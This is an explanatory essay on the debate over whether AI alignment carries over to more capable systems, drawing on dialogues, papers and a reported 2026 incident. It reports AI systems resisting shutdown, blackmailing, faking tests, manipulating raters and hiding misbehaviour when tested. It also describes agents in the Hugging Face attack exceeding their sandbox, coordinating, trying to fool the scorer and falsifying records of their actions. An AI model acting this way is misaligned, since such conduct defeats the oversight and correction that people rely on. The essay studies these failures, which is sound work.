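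Shah agreed that the dangerous situations would differ greatly from the training examples, but he did not think this showed that good behaviour would fail to carry over. He said Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky replied that ability often carries over, as it did when humans, who evolved on the savanna, learned to work in space. He expected an AI's abilities to carry over but not its corrigibility. Corrigibility is his term for motives that would keep an AI from wanting to kill its makers even if they had built it imperfectly, such as a willingness to let them shut it down.

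Soares attributed the difference to what training rewards. He argued that almost every task an AI faces rewards the same general habits of thought, such as planning ahead and finding a way around obstacles. The particular values its developers want are much less present in those tasks. Shah answered that Internet text, which the AI has to predict, contains a lot of human values, and that training on human ratings is quite close to training on values. He also suggested that a more capable AI would already understand the concepts people use, so training might connect its motives to the right concepts more easily than it could in GPT-3.

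Yudkowsky also thinks that corrigibility conflicts with good planning. Someone who wants to send a laser beam across a room will plan to keep fog out of its path, and so has a reason to stop people from filling the room with fog. An AI with a task has a similar reason to stop people from switching it off. If it values finishing the task at 10 and being switched off at 0, it will resist being switched off. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 11, it will try to get itself switched off. It is indifferent only at exactly 10, and the designers would have to keep the two values equal in every situation it meets. MIRI looked for a sensible version of expected utility that avoided both problems. Soares said the researchers had hoped to show that the conflict was superficial, but failed.

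Shah was not convinced that an advanced AI would have to be consistent enough for this conflict to matter. He also had in mind a different target, a scheme called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI treats what people want as unknown and looks for evidence about it. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible steps. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI is consistent, but objected that nobody knows which starting assumptions would let it learn what people really want by watching them. With the wrong assumptions, a weak AI might still pull a person back from a cliff, because that is the better of its two options. Given many more options, it would choose an outcome that didn't include people.

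Yudkowsky returned to the dialogue in February 2022 to answer Shah's question about why the AI's goal would be wrong in the first place. He answered in part that the AI's inner goals only have to match the developers' target in training situations, and he expected the match to fail as the AI grew more powerful. He also argued that an AI that learned its target perfectly would still be dangerous, because people make systematic mistakes when they rate things. If a rater gives an honest report 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 9, a weak AI learns to flatter a little. A much stronger AI that has accurately learned what produces high ratings might manipulate the rater or take control of the ratings.

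In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the failure he expects the "sharp left turn". He expects AI systems at some point to start working really well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He thinks their alignment will predictably fail to carry over with their abilities. In a follow-up essay, he described a system sliding into a "capabilities well" and losing many of the alignment properties it had before. In his view, many kinds of training lead towards general problem-solving because it is useful everywhere, but nothing similar draws an AI towards its developers' values.

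Other researchers have argued the reverse, that alignment carries over further than ability, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out their case. This may be because people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce, as when diners judge a meal they could not cook. The reviewer tries to reconcile the two claims partly by asking how much supervision the AI has, and ends up mostly pessimistic. An AI that a person checks at every step can rely on that person's judgment in new situations, whereas one that works and learns alone cannot.

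According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that improvements in machine learning have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and he expected this to continue. Suppose a method has carried over across ten generations of models. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives it an 11 in 12 chance, or about 92%, of carrying over to the next. But the rule assumes that the next step is like the others. It would give the same 92% for a general who had passed ten loyalty checks, even if he were going to betray his ruler the next day.

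### What evolution can show about training

Yudkowsky and Soares often use human evolution to illustrate how alignment could fail to carry over to more capable systems. For most of history, people's desire for sex usually led to children, which natural selection favored, until contraception separated the two. People's abilities carried over into the new environment, but natural selection's "target" did not.

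Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection had much cruder control than developers have. Selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes of information, and storing even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take over 16,000 times as much space. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network directly. The researchers compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, and are not surprised that the final network has quirks nobody would have predicted.

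They think gradient descent is more like the learning within a brain. Children who grow up in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This example is less reassuring than it looks, since children also leave their parents' religion and choose careers their parents dislike. One defender of the Mechanize essay used the same comparison to argue that ChatGPT sometimes gives wrong answers but does nothing equivalent to a child becoming an artist when their parents wanted them to go to medical school. In his view, developers control their models better than parents control children, especially through their choice of data.

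A critic of the essay replied that fine control over parameters doesn't determine which goal an AI learns, because many goals fit the training data. Suppose that in every training example, the honest answer is also the one raters like. A goal of honesty and a goal of pleasing raters then produce the same behaviour on all of them. Gradient descent can adjust each parameter precisely, but these examples give it no basis for favouring either goal. Developers can add examples in which the two goals conflict, but only if they think of them and can tell which answer is honest. This gives developers an advantage over natural selection, which involved no search for such cases, though the advantage shrinks as the AI's work gets harder to check.

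In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano suggested that breeding animals is a better comparison for AI training, because developers deliberately shape the process. He found it quite plausible that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would have those traits across the present range of human abilities. If the friendliest clever humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might break down only far beyond that range. So he also expects a limit, but he would put it well above the level at which AI first becomes very useful.

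Neither side's case depends entirely on the evolution analogy. Bensinger said that evolution only illustrates how loose the link can be between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants. In Asterisk, Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had already concluded by 2006 that AIs would end up with alien values, when he assumed that people would write AIs by hand. At most, human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want another. A single case is little evidence of how often this happens when the people doing the selecting are watching for it.

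### Studying failures while they are small

In a 2022 essay, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control away from humanity, and that no event is likely to alert everyone beforehand. He also accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky moves between this claim and a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

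He rejects the stronger claim, arguing that researchers can deliberately produce failures in weak models, such as a model that earns rewards by exploiting a mistake in the scoring, and then test remedies. He thinks the main difficulty is that a company can build ever more powerful AI without solving alignment, whereas builders whose bridge falls down have to fix the design. The company also has no way to tell which of the small failures resemble the large one. In his view, this makes the problem far harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

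Shah and Yudkowsky had reached the same distinction seven months earlier, and Shah thought it might explain why Yudkowsky was so confident of disaster. He saw three arguments for the stronger claim. Weak systems might respond to alignment methods only because they lack a core of generality. They might respond only because they are pretending in order to survive. A fast takeoff might also leave hardly any time to examine the last safe systems.

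Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach people something. His example was the 1950s project at Dartmouth College, whose organisers hoped for major progress on AI in a single summer. They learned from falling short that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build general AI the following year. This is a weaker claim than the one Shah had described, and it makes the dispute about how many rounds of failure and repair alignment needs. AI researchers did eventually learn from their failures, but it took decades. A gradual takeoff may allow three rounds, but even a fairly slow one may not allow thirty, and neither Yudkowsky nor Shah estimated how many alignment would take.

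Even a clear warning may not be enough. Yudkowsky imagined a descendant of DeepMind's MuZero visibly manipulating people, and granted that the company's leaders might understand what they were seeing. They could train the system to stop manipulating people where they can see it, but the underlying cause would remain. If they refused to go on, the technology would keep getting easier to build until someone else built it. Shah thought he would also expect trouble if he shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about how hard alignment is. He did not share them, so he saw such a warning as more useful than Yudkowsky did.

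### Handing the problem to intermediate AIs

Shlegeris accepts that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would probably be lethal. But in a discussion of his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said that by the time anyone builds one, weaker AIs will probably have changed the world more than any earlier technology did in a few years. They might automate alignment research, help governments coordinate or frighten the public into action. Some of these changes could do harm, and he agreed that humanity would be foolish to rely on them to save it, but he thought the uncertainty should lower anyone's confidence that everyone will die.

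MacAskill thinks people first have to align or control something slightly weaker than general AI, then use it to help align general AI, and then use both to help with the next system. So he considers it wrong to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also criticises one of the book's central arguments. His path to safety relies on controlling AIs' motives and options well enough to use their labour.

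Whether many small steps are safer than one large step depends on how a step's risk changes with its size. Suppose going from today's systems to a superintelligence in one jump has a 50% chance of ending in a loss of control. The table shows how the risk changes when people divide the jump into equal steps.

| How risk depends on the size of a step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
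| Ten times smaller, a hundred times safer | 50% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Ten times smaller, ten times safer | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| All the risk comes when the AI first could win | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Gradual progress helps a great deal in the first row, very little in the second, and not at all in the third, which describes Bensinger's general. Someone who expects gradual progress to make AI safe assumes that small steps are disproportionately safe, perhaps because people can see and fix the small errors each one introduces.

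Bensinger doubted that slightly superhuman AIs would be much help in solving alignment. If asked to try, he said, they might admit that they are stumped, quietly work against their operators, give confident wrong answers, or visibly get nowhere. He thought an AI that was not smart enough to notice that its own preferences conflict with human interests would probably not be smart enough to do the research either.

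Yudkowsky told Shah that people who hope AI will "help with alignment" picture a weak system when they ask whether it is safe and a powerful one when they ask whether it is useful. In response, Shah gave the example of an AI that knows a great deal about linking the activity inside neural networks to human concepts but has no broad plans of its own. Yudkowsky replied that better transparency would give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop them. Shah suggested that people could also use the tool to correct a network during training, which would answer this objection if it worked. Yudkowsky expected such corrections to teach networks to look better when measured by the tool.

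Bensinger had said that MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, and that only its critics describe MIRI as calling it irrelevant. In his final reply, MacAskill asked how anyone could be sure that the work would be insufficient even with extra time and help from near-human AIs, so that only a worldwide moratorium could make a difference. He puts the risk of a takeover at 1 to 10%, and expects three to five years of progress to fit into one year once AI fully automates AI research. A reader asked why anyone should be confident that the work would be sufficient. That is a fair question for people who want to race ahead, but MacAskill favors having the option to slow down, and he was objecting to near-certainty that the work would fall short.

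Others who hope to rely on intermediate AIs are less optimistic. In the discussion of Shlegeris's review, one participant guessed that there would be about a 50% chance of a takeover if companies let the takeoff run at its default speed and spent 5% of their effort on well-chosen alignment work. He hoped that alignment research would depend less on computing power than capability research does, so that AI helpers could speed it up more. Another thought that AIs improving themselves at 1,000 times human speed would be almost impossible to keep aligned. A third compared the plan to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years.

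### A continuum of power

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize expect neither an AI takeover nor a need for AI to solve alignment. They question why there should be a sharp line between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can, since there is a wide range between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply shut it down but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to spend time in this range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people watch for problems and correct them.

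They make the same point with genetic engineering. If people bred ever cleverer humans over many generations, the last generation could easily defeat everyone else. They think people would still have had more than one try at making the technology safe, because people would have seen many generations in between.

Microsoft shows that an agent can be powerful without being all-powerful. It is less useful as a precedent for control, because its staff live under the same laws as everyone else and can quit, leak documents or go to prison. A government can influence Microsoft through its staff in ways that would not work on a company made of copies of one AI. The breeding example depends on the length of a generation, which is about 25 years for humans and now months for AI.

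Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with dragons to argue that the speed of AI progress doesn't matter. If people enslaved young dragons, it would make little difference whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, since the adults would eventually act together to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether slow-growing dragons would be easier to tame, because dragons don't exist. They prefer to look at the language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far more controllable and better at following instructions. OpenAI released models, noticed problems and patched them, rather than finding a single solution to alignment.

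These gains are evidence because they span a very large increase in capability, but part of the improvement in obedience is an improvement in ability. GPT-1 could not follow most instructions because it did not understand them. Measuring alignment separately would require counting how often a model fails to follow instructions that it understands and could carry out.

The critic who told Mechanize that better-behaved weak models do not help with the one critical try still thought people could learn a little from current systems. He expected people to learn mostly that they never get things quite right, and then to ignore that lesson. In one ending of *AI 2027*, researchers build many transparent AIs and keep only those that seem aligned. Another reader described how this selection might fail if one candidate never thinks about rebelling unless it is certain that nobody is testing it and that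 it would win. That candidate would pass every test, and the researchers would put it in charge of aligning its successors.

Mechanize would say that nobody has evidence of an AI that behaves well until it can win. But the critics are right that the trend from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is hardly any evidence against the possibility of such an AI, since we would expect the same trend either way. The trend is strong evidence against a different idea, that each increase in ability breaks the existing methods.

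### How large the last shift is

The exchange between Collier and Max Harms of MIRI came closest to separating definitions from facts. Collier wrote in Asterisk that if AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance at alignment. Harms replied that a weaker AI that tries and fails to take over might provide useful information, but would not give anyone experience with AIs strong enough to succeed.

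Clara Collier answered that this was true by definition and left out what needed defending. Whether a system can take over the world depends on the world as well as the system. She thinks there is a huge range of capability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't defeat humanity alone, and that what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond. Biologists she had spoken to doubted that any AI could design the weapons in takeover stories without many slow experiments. On this view, better defences postpone the critical try by raising the level of intelligence at which it comes, and each year of delay gives people another year of experience with systems just below that level.

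Collier also challenged the book's defenders over its story of Sable, an AI that finds overnight that it can get round its safeguards. If Sable's abilities are radically new, she argued, the book's argument depends on a discontinuity. But if they are stronger versions of what earlier models had, why would studying those models not help to contain it? One reader took the second option. He said that three technical advances separate Sable from its predecessors, about as many as separated GPT-4 from OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that companies' safeguards have often failed after smaller changes. For example, training a model in English to refuse dangerous requests did not stop it from answering them in Portuguese. Collier replied that many safeguards had worked, so the record was reason for great care but did not show that failure was inevitable.

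By then the two sides were arguing over the factual question of how much changes between the last system that people can safely test and the first that could defeat them. The later system is somewhat more capable, may think in ways its overseers can't follow, and has a new opportunity to defeat them. Gradual progress can make the first two changes small, but it can't remove the third, because no earlier system had a real chance of winning.

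The type of system has so far changed less than Yudkowsky expected. In the dialogue with Shah, he imagined that the dangerous system would be "Living Zero", a descendant of game-playing programs that keeps learning throughout its life. Text-trained models called GPT-5 would still be poor at designing new technology when Living Zero ended the world, so research on chatbots would have been nearly useless. Shah expected researchers to find a way for text models to think longer about harder problems, and they did. Today's strongest systems are still transformers that learned first from text, though developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning. Lessons from one generation are therefore more likely to apply to the next than they would have been in Yudkowsky's scenario.

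A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expected AI to improve gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. He thought the hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research alone but is not yet much more capable than people. If he is right, gradualists will have described nearly the whole path correctly, but the largest step will be the jump to superintelligence, which they most need to be small for alignment lessons to carry over.

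Experiments can measure smaller versions of the shift. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to stand in for human supervisors, and trained GPT-4 on its answers, including its mistakes. If GPT-4 had only copied its supervisor, it would have performed like GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. On predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak model and the strong one. These results support Shah's suggestion that a capable model can learn what its supervisors meant from imperfect examples, though it did so less well on the task closer to alignment. The experiment also didn't test a model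 that had a reason to mislead its supervisor.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit an overseer, and measured how the overseer's success depended on the difference in general ability. They then calculated how well a chain of supervision like MacAskill's would work, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent scores about 9% of the available points.

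| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures suggest that a chain of overseers can be unsafe even when the capability gap at each step is small, and that the choice of task matters a great deal. They are pessimistic by design, because every system tries to defeat its overseer. How well lessons carry over to the first dangerous system depends partly on whether it resembles the student that Burns and colleagues studied, which was not trying to deceive, or the opponent that Engels and colleagues studied.

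## The behaviour of current models as evidence

Researchers on both sides study how today's large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, behave in use and in tests. They want to know whether these models are more like Burns's honest student or Engels's deceptive opponents.

### Six cases of bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training leaves AIs with "alien drives", peculiar aims that mostly coincide with helpfulness. An AI like this and one that deeply wants to help would act alike on an ordinary day, so they look at unusual situations. In the online appendix to their book, under *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six cases:

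1. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, resorted to blackmail, and tried to write malware that spreads itself.
2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, "or at least acted out", a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
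4. xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. After an update, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.
6. Chatbots fed some users' delusions, in cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things, and that Hitler was human, so they think a "human drives" theory fits the list better. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people.

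The Mechanize essay is right that each item looks human. But Yudkowsky and Soares give stranger examples on the same page, which the essay does not answer. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models judged delightful, and a Claude model playing Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to "protect" them. The commentator S.K., in a point-by-point reply to the essay, adds GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. Still, whether behaviour looks human or alien is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since the strangest behaviour on these lists is mostly harmless and the most harmful is familiar from human history.

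Barnett and colleagues think that human-like drives would be reassuring. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and infer that superintelligent AIs should be acceptable too if they are morally similar to people. S.K. replied that one very intelligent human could not wipe out everyone else and rebuild civilisation alone, but would first have to win over many others. He added that if AIs did share our drives, aligning them might be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay thought that a single superintelligent human could be disastrous, because people have selfish preferences that others don't share.

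The argument from rarity is stronger, though it depends on how many decisions AIs make. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one decision out of 100,000, few users will see it. A million such agents, each making 100 decisions a day, would together do it 1,000 times a day.

The first two cases also come from staged tests. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Anthropic says it had no results from the worst tests for the finished version of Opus 4, but believed that it behaved roughly like other models on the market. Anthropic found that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare in the finished version, but more common than in earlier models. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Claude appears so often because only Anthropic sets up such tests, so the list can't show whose models are worst.

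Staged demonstrations sometimes turn out to show less than they first seemed to. Palisade Research reported that an AI had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and linked this to a 2008 prediction that AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves. When researcher Neel Nanda investigated, he found that the models were mostly confused about their instructions. But one commenter on the Mechanize essay complained that people dismiss as toys demonstrations that are only meant to show that a behaviour is possible.

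Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their six cases look just like what the alien-drives theory predicts. However, they drew up the list after the events, and Barnett and colleagues proposed human drives as an explanation even later. Neither side had said beforehand how often it expected such cases, so nobody can work out a likelihood ratio.

### Friendly conversations

Good behaviour raises the same problem. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day, in many situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train AIs to sound friendly.

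Barnett and colleagues think this reply would justify suspicion of anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, and one could say that most possible goals for sharing cookies are not generous. Without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly ignore the possibility of poisoning.

But we trust the coworker because we know that people hardly ever poison their colleagues, not because she brings cookies. Suppose instead that the office had trained her to bring cookies every day, adjusting her until she did. The cookies would then show that the training worked. They wouldn't suggest poison, but we would have to learn about her motives some other way. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who claims that today's AIs are secretly malicious, but it gives no reason to think they are kind.

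Yudkowsky and Soares theorize that today's chatbots have odd aims which ordinary conversation happens to satisfy. They don't claim that the chatbots are plotting. S.K. adds that no current model could survive without people, so one that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. An absence of plots is therefore about equally likely on the sharp-threshold view and the gradual view.

The number of conversations matters only if a kind AI and an AI with odd drives would behave differently in them. Suppose a kind AI does harm in one conversation out of 10,000, and an AI with odd drives does harm in one out of 1,000. After 10,000 conversations without harm, the likelihood ratio would be about 8,000 in favour of the AI being kind. But if both behave equally well in ordinary conversations, the ratio stays at 1 however many there are.

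Long conversations with vulnerable people are more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT will explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, then encourage them anyway. They suggest that it may lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation, or that it may be pursuing something else, such as a certain kind of user satisfaction. This weakens Shah's hope that capable models would be easier to align because they already understand human concepts. The model had the relevant concept but did not act on it, though people often fail in the same way.

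Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained LLMs to write flawed code and found that the models also started to declare themselves Nazis and misbehave in other ways. This suggests that good behaviours may be correlated too, so that training one could improve the rest. Under *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one", and concede that weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. They doubt that such a correlation would help with superintelligence, because a model's idea of goodness may only resemble actual goodness, for example by giving too much weight to social consensus, and may not drive the model's behaviour.

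Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He thinks AIs with alien motives might still be reliable enough for real work, even outside the situations they were trained on. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to count on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down chances to take power.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that each required using a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve.

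Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

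Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out any flag, so they were not looking for the answers. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag as well, and most of the attackers were looking for clues about the scorer so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so submitting the flags would have been enough.

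The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined in because they thought it would help the others. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The investigators noticed only small, obvious trials of this, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the name of an agent that had judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, so that people could honour it.

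In July, before these details came out, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident was a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. He saw no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users. The investigation only partly supports his view, because the agents worked hard to deceive, but their target was the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

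### Who expected it

Many people who fear AI said they had seen the Hugging Face hack coming. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander described it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that Yudkowsky responds to such events by saying, roughly, that he has imagined living through them so often that they no longer affect him.

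thezvi also remarked that if someone had posted the same events as a story on LessWrong, a forum where many of these people write, readers would have dismissed it as too on the nose. That is hard to square with a confident prediction. Those readers may have expected AIs to cheat and to seek more access than they were given, but apparently not a thousand agents organising themselves and making sacrifices for the group within a week.

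In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra listed five things she had got wrong before the investigation: the scale, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to help one another, and their efforts to falsify records. Six months earlier, the typical public case had been a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, she felt this incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months leading agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that the operation could draw in later, stronger models.

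The economist Tyler Cowen took a milder view, and Alexander's reply suggests that Cowen found the limited damage reassuring. Alexander compared him to a patient who relaxes, despite a doctor's warning of cancer, because the first symptom is only a mild cough. Alexander thinks that the incident shows AIs do go rogue, and that other hacks have already shown how much harm hacking can do. The limited damage is weak evidence for either side, because both expect early incidents to be less serious than later ones.

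The attack was better evidence about whether alignment is hard than about whether the threshold is sharp. Suppose someone who thinks alignment is easy had put the chance of such an incident in 2026 at 2%, while someone like Christiano and someone like Yudkowsky had each put it at 15%. An observer who began by thinking the three positions equally likely would end up giving the first about 6% and each of the others about 47%. The 2% and 15% are invented, because nobody had published any such numbers.

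Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks have precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking. The attack was reward hacking, so they had named the right category. Cotra also noticed that the agents pressured one another into sacrifices "in a very human way". But their essay presents these problems as ones that developers patch from version to version, and this attack was far worse than the cases Cotra knew from six months before.

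On the narrower question, the attack partly supports each side. The agents failed where people could see and study them, as Christiano expects of weaker systems, instead of waiting like the AI Yudkowsky describes. But Yudkowsky never said that every early AI would wait, and his imagined descendant of MuZero did not. The agents also made a small version of the waiting AI's calculation. They held back a correct answer because they expected the scorer to catch them, and worked on their disguise instead. They differed from the waiting AI mainly in which overseer they were trying to fool. Cotra wrote that they could easily have tried to fool human investigators if that had been their focus.

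The investigation did not cover three questions whose answers would provide better evidence: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI set the terms, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode.

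### Pauses, ratings and repairs

Alexander reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training and that the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators authorised.

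OpenAI shelved the model against its commercial interest. That decision fits both the cycle of noticing and correcting problems that Barnett and colleagues expect and Yudkowsky's 2021 story of operators who notice trouble and back off but never fix its cause. Neither side attached a probability to its account, and the accounts differ only in what they predict will happen next. If later models stayed within their limits in kinds of situations that nobody had used to correct them, that would support the gradualists.

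Holding back a release also protects people only from damage that a model would do after release. The unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack did its damage during testing, and according to an OpenAI statement that Alexander quotes, it was a research prototype that the company never intended to publish.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September, a "low" rating for misalignment. The rating alone does little to distinguish the two views. If a company would hold back any model with a worse rating, every model it releases will have a good one, whichever view is right. Knowing how many models had failed, and on which tests, would be more useful. Neither side seems to have forecast the rating.

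A third result concerns the hope that AI will help solve alignment. In an August study by Anthropic, AI systems doing alignment research mitigated all ten failures the study targeted. If their true success rate on such problems were 75%, they would mitigate all ten only about 6% of the time, so their true rate is probably higher.

MacAskill's plan depends on results like this one. Bensinger's doubts about AI help with alignment were about slightly superhuman systems working on the whole problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that weak AIs might be unexpectedly useful. The study is therefore evidence against the view that AIs can't do any useful alignment work, which neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had claimed. The result is also limited because the AIs mitigated failures, which is less than removing their causes, and someone had already identified all ten failures. Finding unknown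 failures may be harder for AIs, which did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations.

The Hugging Face investigation also tested AI oversight. The three investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told reporters that it was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect the model to sabotage this investigation, but doubts that investigators will be able to say the same in future.

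### When a model recognises a test

Many of the reassuring results come from tests, and S.K. thinks leading models probably know when someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching will pass any test it recognises.

Suppose a bad model misbehaves in one out of ten situations where it thinks nobody is checking, and never when it recognises a test. A good model never misbehaves. The table shows how strongly 100 clean tests in a row suggest that a model is good.

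| Share of tests the bad model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Likelihood ratio in favour of the good model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | About 38,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | About 170 |
| 95% | 61% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests. If it recognises 99% of them, an evaluator needs about 10,000 clean tests, instead of 100, to reach a ratio above 20,000.

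Gradualists lose the most when models can recognise tests, because they hope to learn about each generation by testing it. But the sharp-threshold side can't treat a clean record as a sign of deception, since a model with nothing to hide would pass as well as one that hides its aims. Bad results also become weaker evidence, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario may play the villain when the story seems to call for one. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for this when they wrote that nine models had "at least acted out" a willingness to kill.

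The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved badly even though they knew they were being tested, because they wanted a passing score and thought they could trick the scorer. They tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. Wijk and colleagues were not sure why, and suggested that the agents may not have cared who read their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, records of reasoning are better evidence than test scores, but only while developers keep them out of training.

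Unstaged incidents avoid the problem of play-acting, but people learn about them only when a company discloses them. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not know for sure, because companies still don't have to report such incidents. Without a complete record, neither side can tell whether these failures are becoming more common with each generation of models or companies have just started to admit them.

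## The bets they made and the bets they could not agree on

Nobody can work out how much the Hugging Face attack should change an observer's views, because nobody published a probability for it beforehand. Christiano and Yudkowsky did publish probabilities for one event, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky won that bet in July 2025. The two men looked for other bets and found almost none that each had a chance of winning.

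### How they settled on the Olympiad

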